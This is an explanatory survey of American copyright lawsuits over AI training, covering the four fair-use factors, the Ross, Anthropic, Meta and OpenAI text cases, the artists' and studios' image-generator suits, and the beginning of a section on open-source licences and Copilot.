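Fair use began as a rule that judges made, and Congress wrote it into the copyright statute in 1976. The statute lists four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. A judge asks whether the copier did something new with the work, and whether the use was commercial.
2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than news reports.
3. The amount copied, compared with the whole work and with what the purpose required.
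4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors together instead of counting them, and the first and fourth usually matter most. The copier has to prove that the use was fair. Judges decided the cases below without a trial, by summary judgment, because they thought the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered.

Disputes over the first factor are mostly about transformative use, meaning a use with a different purpose or character from the original. The Supreme Court adopted the idea in 1994, in a case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", and applied it more strictly in 2023. In the 2023 case, Andy Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court ruled against the foundation despite Warhol's new style, because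 Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines.

Developers rely most on the 2015 Google Books ruling, in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that it was fair use for Google to scan millions of books without permission. Google copied each book whole, but readers could only search the text and see short snippets. Developers say training is similar, since the model processes whole works and the public sees new text. Creators answer that Google's search index, unlike a generative model, could not produce books that compete with theirs.

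### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters's database Westlaw prints headnotes above each court opinion. A headnote states one point of law, usually in under 800 characters, and links to the passage it comes from. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million opinions, which nobody owns. It first tried to license Westlaw, according to the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), but Thomson Reuters does not let customers use the database to develop a competitor.

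Ross then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took thousands of questions from headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to that headnote. Ross's program was therefore learning from the editors' judgement as well as their wording. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, examined 2,830 headnotes and found that for 2,243 of them, the memo's question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

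Bibas left fair use to a jury in 2023, but reversed that decision in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, the first and fourth factors favoured Thomson Reuters, and the second and third favoured Ross. Headnotes involve little creativity, and Ross's customers never saw them. But Ross had copied them to make a competing research tool, and Bibas thought the effect on a potential market for AI training data was also enough to count against Ross. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that Bibas barely engaged with earlier cases. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* notes that Bibas did not discuss Google Books when deciding whether the use was transformative.

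The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use. Ross had presented the case as one about the future of legal AI, but Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Much depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose of the copying. Teaching a machine which passages answer which questions looks new, but if Ross's purpose was to sell legal research, it was the same as Westlaw's, and the model was only a step in making a rival. The court held that Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross had advertised its prices as in line with Westlaw's, and some law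 firms had switched.

Ross's lawyer argued that the company had not harmed the market because nobody buys a single headnote. At the hearing, the judges compared this with an earlier case about Disney film trailers, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Nobody bought the trailers separately either, but a website that took them still reduced the value of Disney's own site. Ross also argued that there was no market for headnotes as training data because only Ross had used them for AI. But Thomson Reuters had trained one of its own search products on them.

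The Authors Alliance, a writers' group that supports fair use, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger as well as fair use. Merger is the doctrine that copyright does not protect a sentence when there are very few ways to express the idea in it. The criticism has some force, because Thomson Reuters tells its editors to follow the judge's language where they can and to be accurate and brief. But the 2,243 headnotes were the ones that differed most clearly from the opinions, so there were at least two ways to state each point, the judge's and the editor's.

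The ruling does not decide the cases about chatbots. Ross's product quoted public judicial opinions and wrote nothing new. Thomson Reuters said in its brief, "This is not a generative AI case" and accepted that training might be fair in other circumstances (*Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, Practice Source). Courts in New York and California also do not have to follow the Third Circuit. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) still sees the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. The warning seems strongest for narrow products, because a general chatbot has many purposes that no novel shares. A service that trains on one novelist's books to sell imitations of them would look much more like Ross.

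Five months earlier, in April 2026, the same appeals court had held that UpCodes, a for-profit company that posts technical standards online, was likely to win on fair use because governments had made those standards part of the law. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* argues that AI developers can use some of the ruling's language about copying full texts, but calls the comparison limited.

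### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco divided the company's copying into separate uses and applied the four factors to each.

Alsup called the first use, training, "transformative—spectacularly so" and compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. Only the second factor went against Anthropic, because the books were creative. Anthropic had copied them whole, but Alsup thought that reasonable for training, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. Under the fourth factor, the authors argued that training would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also thought copyright did not entitle them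 to a market in training licences.

The second use was the scanning of printed books. Anthropic had bought millions, many second-hand, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Alsup found this fair even without considering training, because each file replaced a printed copy that Anthropic owned and the company did not pass the files to outsiders.

The third use was keeping pirated books. Before it began buying books, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library, and it meant to keep even those it decided not to train on. All four factors weighed against Anthropic, since it had taken whole creative works that it could have bought, and each download replaced a sale. Buying a printed copy later did not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

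Alsup refused Anthropic's request for an early appeal. American law lets an author claim up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, without proving any loss. Roughly 480,000 titles were at stake, so damages could have reached about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before trial.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Chhabria agreed that training the Llama models was highly transformative, that copying whole books was reasonable for the purpose, and that the second factor favoured the authors but carried little weight. But he thought Alsup had brushed aside the most important factor, the effect on the market.

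The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but the evidence showed that it would produce no more than about 50 words of any of them. Later research on memorisation was consistent with this, recovering almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B. The authors also argued that they had lost licence fees from Meta, but Chhabria rejected this argument as circular.

Chhabria was interested in market dilution, a theory the authors had barely raised. He suggested that a company that trains on biographies could enable people to generate endless new ones. Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep selling, but less well-known books about Johnson might not. Chhabria expected this kind of harm to defeat fair use in many cases, so that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". Meta won because the authors, in Chhabria's words,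 "made the wrong arguments" and offered almost nothing to rebut Meta's expert evidence that Llama had not reduced sales.

The case was not a class action, so the ruling binds only those 13 authors. An attempt at an early appeal failed. In the remaining claim, the authors say that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them from shadow libraries, because it used BitTorrent software, which normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading the rest. Chhabria judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training. That reasoning is harder to extend to uploads, because sending pieces of a book to other users does not train a model.

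The table shows whether the judges counted each factor for or against fair use. The findings for Ross come from the trial ruling that the Third Circuit upheld.

| Use | Purpose | Nature of work | Amount | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross: training a legal search tool on headnotes | Against | For | For | Against | Not fair |
| Anthropic: training on books | For | Against | For | For | Fair |
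| Anthropic: scanning books it had bought | For | Slightly against | For | Neutral | Fair |
| Anthropic: keeping pirated books | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair |
| Meta: training on books | For | Against | For | For, on the evidence offered | Fair |

### The OpenAI cases

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is handling a coordinated group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and authors represented by the Authors Guild. The news publishers say the companies copied 10.8 million articles. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment.

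OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) goes through the fair use factors in order. On the purpose of the use, OpenAI argues that journalists write for human readers, while it wanted to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. On the nature of the works, it describes the articles as highly factual and points out that they include a 1976 television schedule and a list of snowfall totals. On the amount used, it argues that what matters is how much text reaches the public, as in the Google Books case.

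On the fourth factor, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in 20 million conversations, and no copied text in more than 68,000 answers to questions about 710 randomly chosen articles. When the publishers' experts deliberately tried to extract text, they got an average of less than 4.4 percent of each article they succeeded with, compared with the 16 percent of a book that researchers managed to see in the Google Books case. The economist Avi Goldfarb, whom OpenAI hired, studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. More than 95 percent of the Times's articles in the case were also published before OpenAI existed, and few people read a newspaper for old articles.

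OpenAI also cites the growth in the Times's revenue and subscriptions since ChatGPT's release. This is weak evidence, because a newspaper can grow and still lose readers it would otherwise have had. Goldfarb's study of individual users is better suited to the question. OpenAI says that the publishers criticised the study but produced no analysis of their own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the public filings redact the traffic figures and revenue comparisons, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

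The publishers' experts argue that ChatGPT replaces news because it meets people's demand for information. OpenAI answers that nobody owns information, and the Google Books ruling helps it on this point. The Second Circuit held that if a snippet tells readers a historical fact and they no longer need the book, the lost sale does not count against fair use. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the publishers asked Stein in October 2026 not to rule for the companies and accused them of wanting to be free to copy entire articles.

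The publishers have a better argument about Browse, the ChatGPT feature that reads web pages while answering a question. Training on a 1975 article has little effect on the market for today's news, but an answer that draws on this morning's report could replace a visit to the newspaper's site. OpenAI replies that Browse extracts facts from several pages, limits how many words it takes from each and links to its sources. It also says that more than 96 percent of the copies alleged in the Browse claim were short search results from Microsoft's Bing, not articles.

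Other organisations also sent Stein briefs. The Copyright Alliance supported the plaintiffs and argued that Google Books and the California rulings were poor guides. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI quoted 20 of the briefs in its favour, including the government's, and that Stein had not ruled by 2 November.

### Two positions from the government

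The U.S. Copyright Office published its report on training in May 2025, a month before the California rulings. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The Office thought training a general model on a large and varied corpus would often be transformative, though less so if the model produced work for the same audience as the originals. It thought answering questions from freshly retrieved articles, as Browse does, was less likely to be transformative when the answer served as a shortened version of the article.

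On the fourth factor, the Office counted lost sales, lost licence fees and dilution, though it admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory". Lost fees would count against a developer where licences were available or likely to become available, but not where licensing proved impossible. President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after the report came out, and she is challenging the dismissal in court.

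The Justice Department took nearly the opposite position in a filing to Stein on 1 September 2026. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training language models on written works is extraordinarily transformative and that the fourth factor heavily favours OpenAI. In a footnote, it rejects the Copyright Office's view of dilution and says that this view deserves no deference. On policy, the Department shares the worry that only the largest technology companies could afford licences. It also argues that the fees would mostly benefit old media companies with large archives, and that foreign competitors that ignore American copyright would gain an advantage.

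The Department's views do not bind a judge. Ross cited the statement in its appeal and lost four weeks after the Department filed it. Thomson Reuters had told the Third Circuit that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

### Whether lost training fees count as harm

Suppose a novelist says that a developer should have paid her $500 to train on her book. The developer owed her the $500 only if training was not fair use, so a judge who counts it as a loss when deciding fair use assumes the answer. If a lost fee were enough to rule out fair use, fair use would hardly exist, because parodists and book reviewers could also have paid for licences.

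In 1994 the Second Circuit considered whether lost licence fees count as market harm, in a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles. It counted the publishers' lost fees, but only for markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house, so the judges could point to a real market instead of assuming one. The Copyright Alliance makes the same argument about AI, citing the Associated Press's and Axel Springer's agreements with OpenAI and the New York Times's with Amazon as proof that a market exists.

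These agreements are weaker evidence of a market for training rights than they seem. Sag argues that licences for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not establish a wider market for training. The Justice Department points out that publishers can sell live or paywalled material however the courts rule. A company that pays for a newspaper's daily feed gets something it could not easily scrape, so the price is a poor measure of what the right to train on an old article is worth. Companies that signed because they feared losing in court were paying partly to avoid legal uncertainty, so it is partly circular to cite their deals as evidence against fair use.

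Texaco's scientists copied the articles for much the same reason that subscribers bought them. The Second Circuit has since held that copyright owners cannot claim the market for a transformative use simply by selling licences for it. Whether a lost training fee counts as market harm therefore depends mostly on the first factor, the purpose and character of the use. Bibas could count the potential market for training data because he had already found that Ross's purpose was not transformative, while Alsup and Chhabria found the training in their cases transformative and did not count it. Even for Ross, a lost fee is an odd way to describe the harm, since Thomson Reuters would not have sold it a licence to build a competitor.

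A judge who thinks training is only slightly transformative could still give some weight to lost licensing fees, and the growing number of licensing deals would then matter. A novelist would first have to persuade the judge that the purpose of training is only slightly transformative.

### Whether copyright recognises dilution

The case for dilution begins with the wording of the fourth factor, the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" a work. The statute does not require the competing work to resemble the original. If a company trains a model on romance novels and its customers then use it to publish thousands more, the original novels may sell fewer copies because of the training.

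The Justice Department objects that training and output are separate uses, and that training cannot replace anything because it shows nothing to the public. This argument is weak because the Department counts the outputs when they help OpenAI. Its examples of the public benefits of training are stories, songs and film scripts that people write with the finished model, so the competing novels should count too.

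Its other objection is stronger. Copyright protects expression, so a rival who copies no expression does no harm that copyright recognises. A new romance writer can ruin an older one's sales without infringing, because nobody owns the genre. Precedent supports this. In the 1994 parody case, the Supreme Court said that a harsh parody might destroy demand for the original without causing harm that copyright recognises, so the fourth factor cannot cover every lost sale. The Google Books ruling also excluded sales lost for reasons other than the protected text.

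Chhabria acknowledged that dilution had never made a difference in a case before, but he argued that no earlier technology could turn one act of copying into an almost unlimited supply of competing works, and that fair use has to adapt to such changes. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren for the same reason. The Justice Department responds with the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. It says that, on Chhabria's reasoning, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

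That does not follow, since the fourth factor depends on the size of the effect and one more novelist barely affects Hemingway's sales. But the example does show an awkward result of the theory, which is that two people could copy the same book for the same purpose and only the more productive one would be liable.

Sag also argues that copyright gives rights to individuals, while dilution is a collective harm. Each author sues over particular books, and removing those books from the corpus would hardly reduce the number of competing works. The Supreme Court has partly answered this by telling judges to ask what would happen if everyone did what the copier did. This lets a court consider the whole corpus at once, but the Justice Department insists that even then the competing works must be similar to the original. Sag accepts that indirect substitution might count in suitable cases. It might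 count, for example, when a company fine-tunes a model on one novelist's books to imitate her, because the link between her books and the competing ones is then direct.

Judge Stein has to follow Second Circuit precedent, so the dilution theory is least promising for the news publishers, whose readers largely want facts. Novelists have a better chance because people buy novels for the writing. Even if a court accepts the theory, authors still need evidence of dilution, which the 13 authors suing Meta lacked. The marketplace studies do not isolate the effect of unlicensed training.

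### Pirated copies

A lost sale is easier to prove than a lost fee for a training licence. Publishers sell books to the public, so a company that downloads a pirated novel has avoided paying the retail price, whatever the law says about training licences. Judges and lawyers agree that this matters, but they disagree about where it belongs in the fair use analysis.

Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that training could not excuse. He also doubted that any company could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it could have bought it. Chhabria treated downloading as a step towards training. He would have considered evidence that Meta's downloads had helped the shadow libraries, but the plaintiffs offered none. The Copyright Office thought that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against a developer but not settle the matter, and the Copyright Alliance wants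 it to weigh heavily. Sag argues that piracy should be considered under the fourth factor and not as a separate use.

These differences could be worth billions of dollars. Under Alsup's approach, a company whose training is ruled fair use can still owe damages for every pirated book it kept, while under Sag's, the piracy is one of several considerations and a highly transformative purpose may outweigh it.

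Stein will have to choose an approach in the authors' case, because he has let them pursue a separate claim that OpenAI downloaded books from shadow libraries, according to Particle News' *Judge Lets Authors’ Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI*. The Justice Department's argument may not help OpenAI here, because it defends only training and treats collecting works as a separate stage with its own legal questions. If Stein accepts that separation in order to reject dilution, OpenAI will find it harder to justify the downloads by how it used the books.

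Developers can avoid the problem by buying printed books and scanning them, as Anthropic later did. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer then owes nothing beyond the price of each book, and authors receive none of that money if the developer buys second-hand.

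## The artists' and studios' lawsuits over image generators

Illustrators sued AI companies months before novelists did, but the illustrators' case has moved more slowly. No American judge has yet decided whether training Stable Diffusion or Midjourney on copyrighted pictures was fair use. Film studios and a car-photography company have since sued as well, using different evidence.

### The first complaint

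In January 2023 Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in San Francisco. DeviantArt, a site where artists show their work, offered an image generator called DreamUp that ran on Stable Diffusion, but had not trained a model itself. The artists proposed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They accused the companies of infringing copyright, stripping out copyright management information and exploiting artists' names, and DeviantArt of breaking its own terms of service.

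Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims in October 2023. The owner of an American work has to register it before suing, and Ortiz and McKernan had no valid registration. Midjourney's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, reports in *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* that Orrick permanently dismissed their copyright claims and limited Andersen's to pictures she had registered.

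One claim survived, that Stability had copied Andersen's pictures to train its model. Andersen relied on a search for her name on Have I Been Trained? to show that her work was in the training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023) reports that Orrick found this sufficient at such an early stage. He let the artists try again on most of the other claims, but told them to explain what each company had done and what they meant by "compressed copies" of their art in Stable Diffusion.

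### What survived in August 2024

The artists filed a new complaint that added seven plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway, which they say helped train Stable Diffusion. Orrick ruled on it in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). At this stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case, so the ruling did not find that anyone had infringed.

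| Claim | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pictures for training | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Continues |
| Using or distributing a model that contains copies | All four | Continues |
| Inducing users to infringe | Stability, Runway | Continues |
| False endorsement and imitation of trade dress | Midjourney | Continues |
| Removing copyright management information | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Dismissed for good |
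| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Dismissed for good |
| Unjust enrichment | All four | Dismissed, with one more chance to plead it |

Orrick followed another judge's ruling about GitHub Copilot and held that the copyright management information claim required an output identical to the artist's work, which none of the ten artists could show. The contract claim failed because DeviantArt's terms did not stop it from using a model that someone else had trained on pictures scraped from its site.

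The unjust enrichment claim came closer to what many artists are angry about. The artists argued that the companies had profited from imitating their styles and trading on their reputations. But the complaint they filed was about the use of their works, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims.

### Whether Stable Diffusion is a copy of the art

The training claim concerns the copies that Stability made while building its model. The compressed-copy theory concerns the finished model, and goes roughly like this:

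1. Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of the pictures it was trained on.
2. If it can reproduce a picture, the picture must be in its weights in some form.
3. The form of a copy does not matter in copyright law. A film is the same film on videotape or on disc.
4. So the model is a copy of those pictures, and a company that distributes it distributes them.

Orrick accepted the third step and said that storing a work as a mathematical representation did not rule out the claim. To support the first step, the artists quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, who had said the model could "recreate" any of the images compressed into it. His remark is decent evidence of how Stability promoted the model, but the model is far too small to hold all the images, so the remark is a poor guide to how it works.

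The artists also cited the extraction experiments on Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt answered that the researchers had tried 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated pictures and found near-copies of only 109, or about 0.03 percent. Orrick would not weigh that evidence before the parties had investigated the facts. When he does, the artists will need to show that the model can reproduce their own pictures. Andersen's widely reposted comics are more likely to be reproducible than a painting that appears on one portfolio page.

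This theory is also poorly suited to a class action. One proposed class would cover American owners of any registered work in LAION-5B that was used in training, but memorisation varies greatly from picture to picture. By contrast, the claim that Stability copied every picture in order to train is much the same for every owner.

The theory that the model itself contains the artists' work matters most for DeviantArt, which trained no model and would otherwise have little liability. The theory would also make every download of Stable Diffusion a potential infringement. A British court rejected a similar argument in Getty Images' case against Stability, and in 2023 Judge Chhabria dismissed a related theory against Meta because the authors had not alleged that Llama was an adaptation of their books or that its output resembled them. Judge Orrick thought image generators were different enough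 to let the artists' case continue.

### Inducing users to infringe

The inducement theory holds that users commit the infringement and that the companies are liable for encouraging it. Two older Supreme Court cases set its limits. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people had plenty of lawful uses for them. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company that had promoted its software for piracy.

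Stability argued that it was like Sony because people can use Stable Diffusion to make pictures that don't resemble anyone's work. Orrick rejected the comparison for the time being because, by the artists' account, Stable Diffusion was built largely from copyrighted works and draws on them whenever it runs, unlike a video recorder. He also counted Mostaque's remark against the company. The thinner evidence about Runway was that it had helped to develop the model, knew how it worked, distributed it and sold products that included it.

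### Midjourney's list of artists

David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat platform where people used the generator, and promoted it as a list of styles Midjourney could produce. The list included Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye, who sued under the Lanham Act, the American trademark statute, which also forbids companies to mislead customers about who endorses a product.

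The false endorsement claim depends on whether a reasonably careful customer would think that these artists had approved of Midjourney. The company replied that the list showed only which names its model recognised, and that Holz had said they came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering. The list on its own seems weak evidence of endorsement, because few people would suppose that 4,700 artists had all agreed to endorse the company. The artists also cite Midjourney's public showcase, which included pictures that users had made with prompts containing the artists' names.

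Their other Lanham Act claim is about trade dress, the overall look of a product that tells buyers who made it. The complaint describes Kaye's trade dress, for instance, as three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen. Orrick let the claim continue based on these descriptions, the names and the way the generator linked the two, taken together. He acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have "almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style, and said he would decide the issue on a full record.

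These claims matter especially to Rutkowski. He is not among the six plaintiffs the 2024 order lists as having registered works in LAION-5B, so his case depends largely on the use of his name.

### Why the artists are still waiting

The trial was once due to start on 8 September 2026, according to NYU JIPEL, a New York University law journal, but it now has no date. On 29 September 2027, four years and eight months after the artists sued, Orrick will hear arguments about whether to certify the class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial.

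The two sides spent the first 19 months arguing over the complaint and have since fought over evidence. In early 2025 they disagreed about how many witnesses the artists could question under oath. That summer a magistrate judge stopped the artists from showing the companies' most confidential material to their chosen expert, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist whose team makes tools that protect art from AI training. Orrick upheld the decision in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

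The artists requested both extensions that Judge Orrick granted in 2026, the second over Stability's opposition. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) quotes his warning: "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.

Because of the delay, the first rulings on fair use for generative AI will have come from cases about text. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that Midjourney and Runway both filed briefs supporting OpenAI in October 2026. Both companies evidently think the text cases matter to them.

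### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed in September, and Judge John Kronstadt has combined the cases. The studios also object to training, but they rely heavily on Midjourney-generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Batman.

These pictures make it easier for the studios than for the artists to show that their work was used in training. Andersen needed a search engine to argue that her comics were in the corpus, whereas a recognisable Darth Vader is itself strong evidence that Midjourney trained on pictures of him. Midjourney told Judge Orrick that pictures resembling the artists' work might have come from unregistered pieces, or might share only features that nobody owns, but that argument is hard to make about Batman. Models are also more likely to memorise images that appear often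 in their training data, and the web contains far more pictures of Batman than of a lesser-known illustrator's character.

This evidence also makes fair use harder to argue. A judge might accept that Midjourney had a transformative purpose in training on film stills and still see nothing transformative in selling a picture of Darth Vader. Disney makes money by licensing pictures of its characters, so the market it loses is also clear.

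The studios can also afford a long fight over evidence. An order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a named person must also swear that nothing is missing. Midjourney has in turn pressed for details of the studios' use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge granted part of the request in June and found the rest irrelevant or privileged.

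### Two prompts

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a dragon above a ruined city and adds Greg Rutkowski's name to the prompt. To win a copyright claim over the resulting image, Rutkowski would have to identify a particular painting of his and show that the image copies its expression, such as the design of the dragon or the arrangement of the scene. He would lose if the two shared only brushwork, palette and mood, as he would against a human painter.

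The user then asks for Darth Vader eating breakfast. American courts protect a character in its own right if it is distinctive and keeps the same recognisable traits from one appearance to the next. Vader's helmet, cape and breathing mask are enough to meet that test, so the picture can infringe even though it copies no frame from any film.

Copyright protects an artist's characters but not their style, because a style is a way of making pictures and a character is something an artist has made. Rutkowski's style, described in his complaint as "a classical painting style", belongs to a tradition that other painters started. If the first of them could have owned it, Rutkowski would have needed their permission to use it. As Orrick put it, the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings".

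Some illustrators could argue that an image generator copies their recurring characters. Andersen's best-known comic has a recurring heroine with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt, and a generator that draws this woman in a new situation may be copying a character. An illustrator who repeatedly draws a one-eared fox in a red scarf could make the same argument if she could persuade a judge that the fox was distinctive enough. The argument would not work for an illustrator who draws a different fox every time.

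None of this defeats the claim about training, because Stability may have infringed by copying 500 drawings even if everything it learned from them was free for anyone to use. But this does weaken the illustrator's evidence of harm, because the commissions she loses to imitations of her style count as harm only if the court accepts something like market dilution.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on secondary liability

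Secondary liability means responsibility for someone else's infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed it in a case that Sony Music and other record companies had brought against Cox, an internet provider whose customers shared pirated music. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that contributory infringement, one form of secondary liability, now requires intent. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the company took specific steps to encourage infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

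Midjourney plainly has lawful uses, so the studios' contributory claim requires proof that the company encouraged infringement. In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the claim. The studios replied that their complaints are "replete with allegations showing Midjourney's intent", according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered that nothing in the complaints amounted to clear, affirmative encouragement. Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October.

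The Cox ruling probably weakens one of the studios' favourite arguments, that Midjourney already blocks gore and adult content and could block their characters too. Under Cox, failing to prevent infringement is not the same as encouraging it. Ambartsumian, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, thinks character filters would make Midjourney's position look more like Sony's in the video recorder case, but that the company does not want them because users like recognisable characters.

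The filters are better evidence for another of the studios' claims, vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits from infringement it could have stopped. Midjourney's motion did not address that claim. Cox does not protect a company from liability for its own copying. Midjourney makes each picture on its own computers and sends it to the user, so a judge might decide that Midjourney, not the person who typed "Darth Vader", made the copy.

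The artists' inducement claim looks more vulnerable. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) reports that a court has since held that inducement is not a separate claim, only a way to prove the intent that contributory infringement requires. That holding probably does the artists little harm. The bigger problem is that Orrick relied partly on how Stable Diffusion works and on Runway's knowledge of it, while the Supreme Court now requires specific acts of encouragement. The artists can still cite Mostaque's remark against Stability, but they have nothing comparable from Runway.

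### EVOX's car photographs

EVOX Productions, which photographs cars and licenses the pictures, sued Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. It says that about 104,000 of its photographs were in the LAION datasets. Its position is somewhere between the illustrators' and the studios', because it has a large catalogue and paying customers but no famous characters.

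PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) describes the companies' replies. Stability says EVOX is trying to own a "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. This seems a strong answer to the claim about outputs, since those are obvious choices for anyone photographing a car for a catalogue, and EVOX did not design the cars. It does not answer the claim about training, where Stability relies on fair use. Stability also cites Cox and says users make the pictures, while Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model. A hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

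Stability's other defence is that EVOX sued too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stability says this period started by October 2022, when Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public. EVOX could answer that the period starts only when an owner discovers the copying, or should have. A class action also usually pauses the period for the people it would cover, which could help owners of registered pictures in LAION-5B. If neither argument succeeds, illustrators who have been waiting for the outcome of Andersen's case may already have lost the right to sue over the original training.

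## Open-source code, Copilot and the duty to credit

Open-source programmers let anyone copy, change and sell their code on certain conditions, and many object that coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot pass it on without meeting those conditions. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI. A federal appeals court rejected their main claim in September 2026, but left two claims for breach of contract undecided.

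### What the licences require

The permissive MIT licence lets a company put licensed code in a product and keep the rest of the product's code secret. In return, the company must include the author's copyright notice and the licence text in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Under the GPL, a copyleft licence, anyone who distributes a program built on the code must also offer the program's own source code under the GPL. A company that only uses the program internally has no such duty. Ignoring either licence deprives the author of credit, and ignoring the GPL also deprives everyone else of improvements they should have been able to use.

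Programmers usually put the notice at the top of a file, as in this invented example:

```python
# Copyright (c) 2019 Mara Quill
# Licensed under the MIT License; see LICENSE.txt

def shelf_title(title):
    for article in ("The ", "An ", "A "):
        if title.startswith(article):
            return title[len(article):] + ", " + article.strip()
    return title
```

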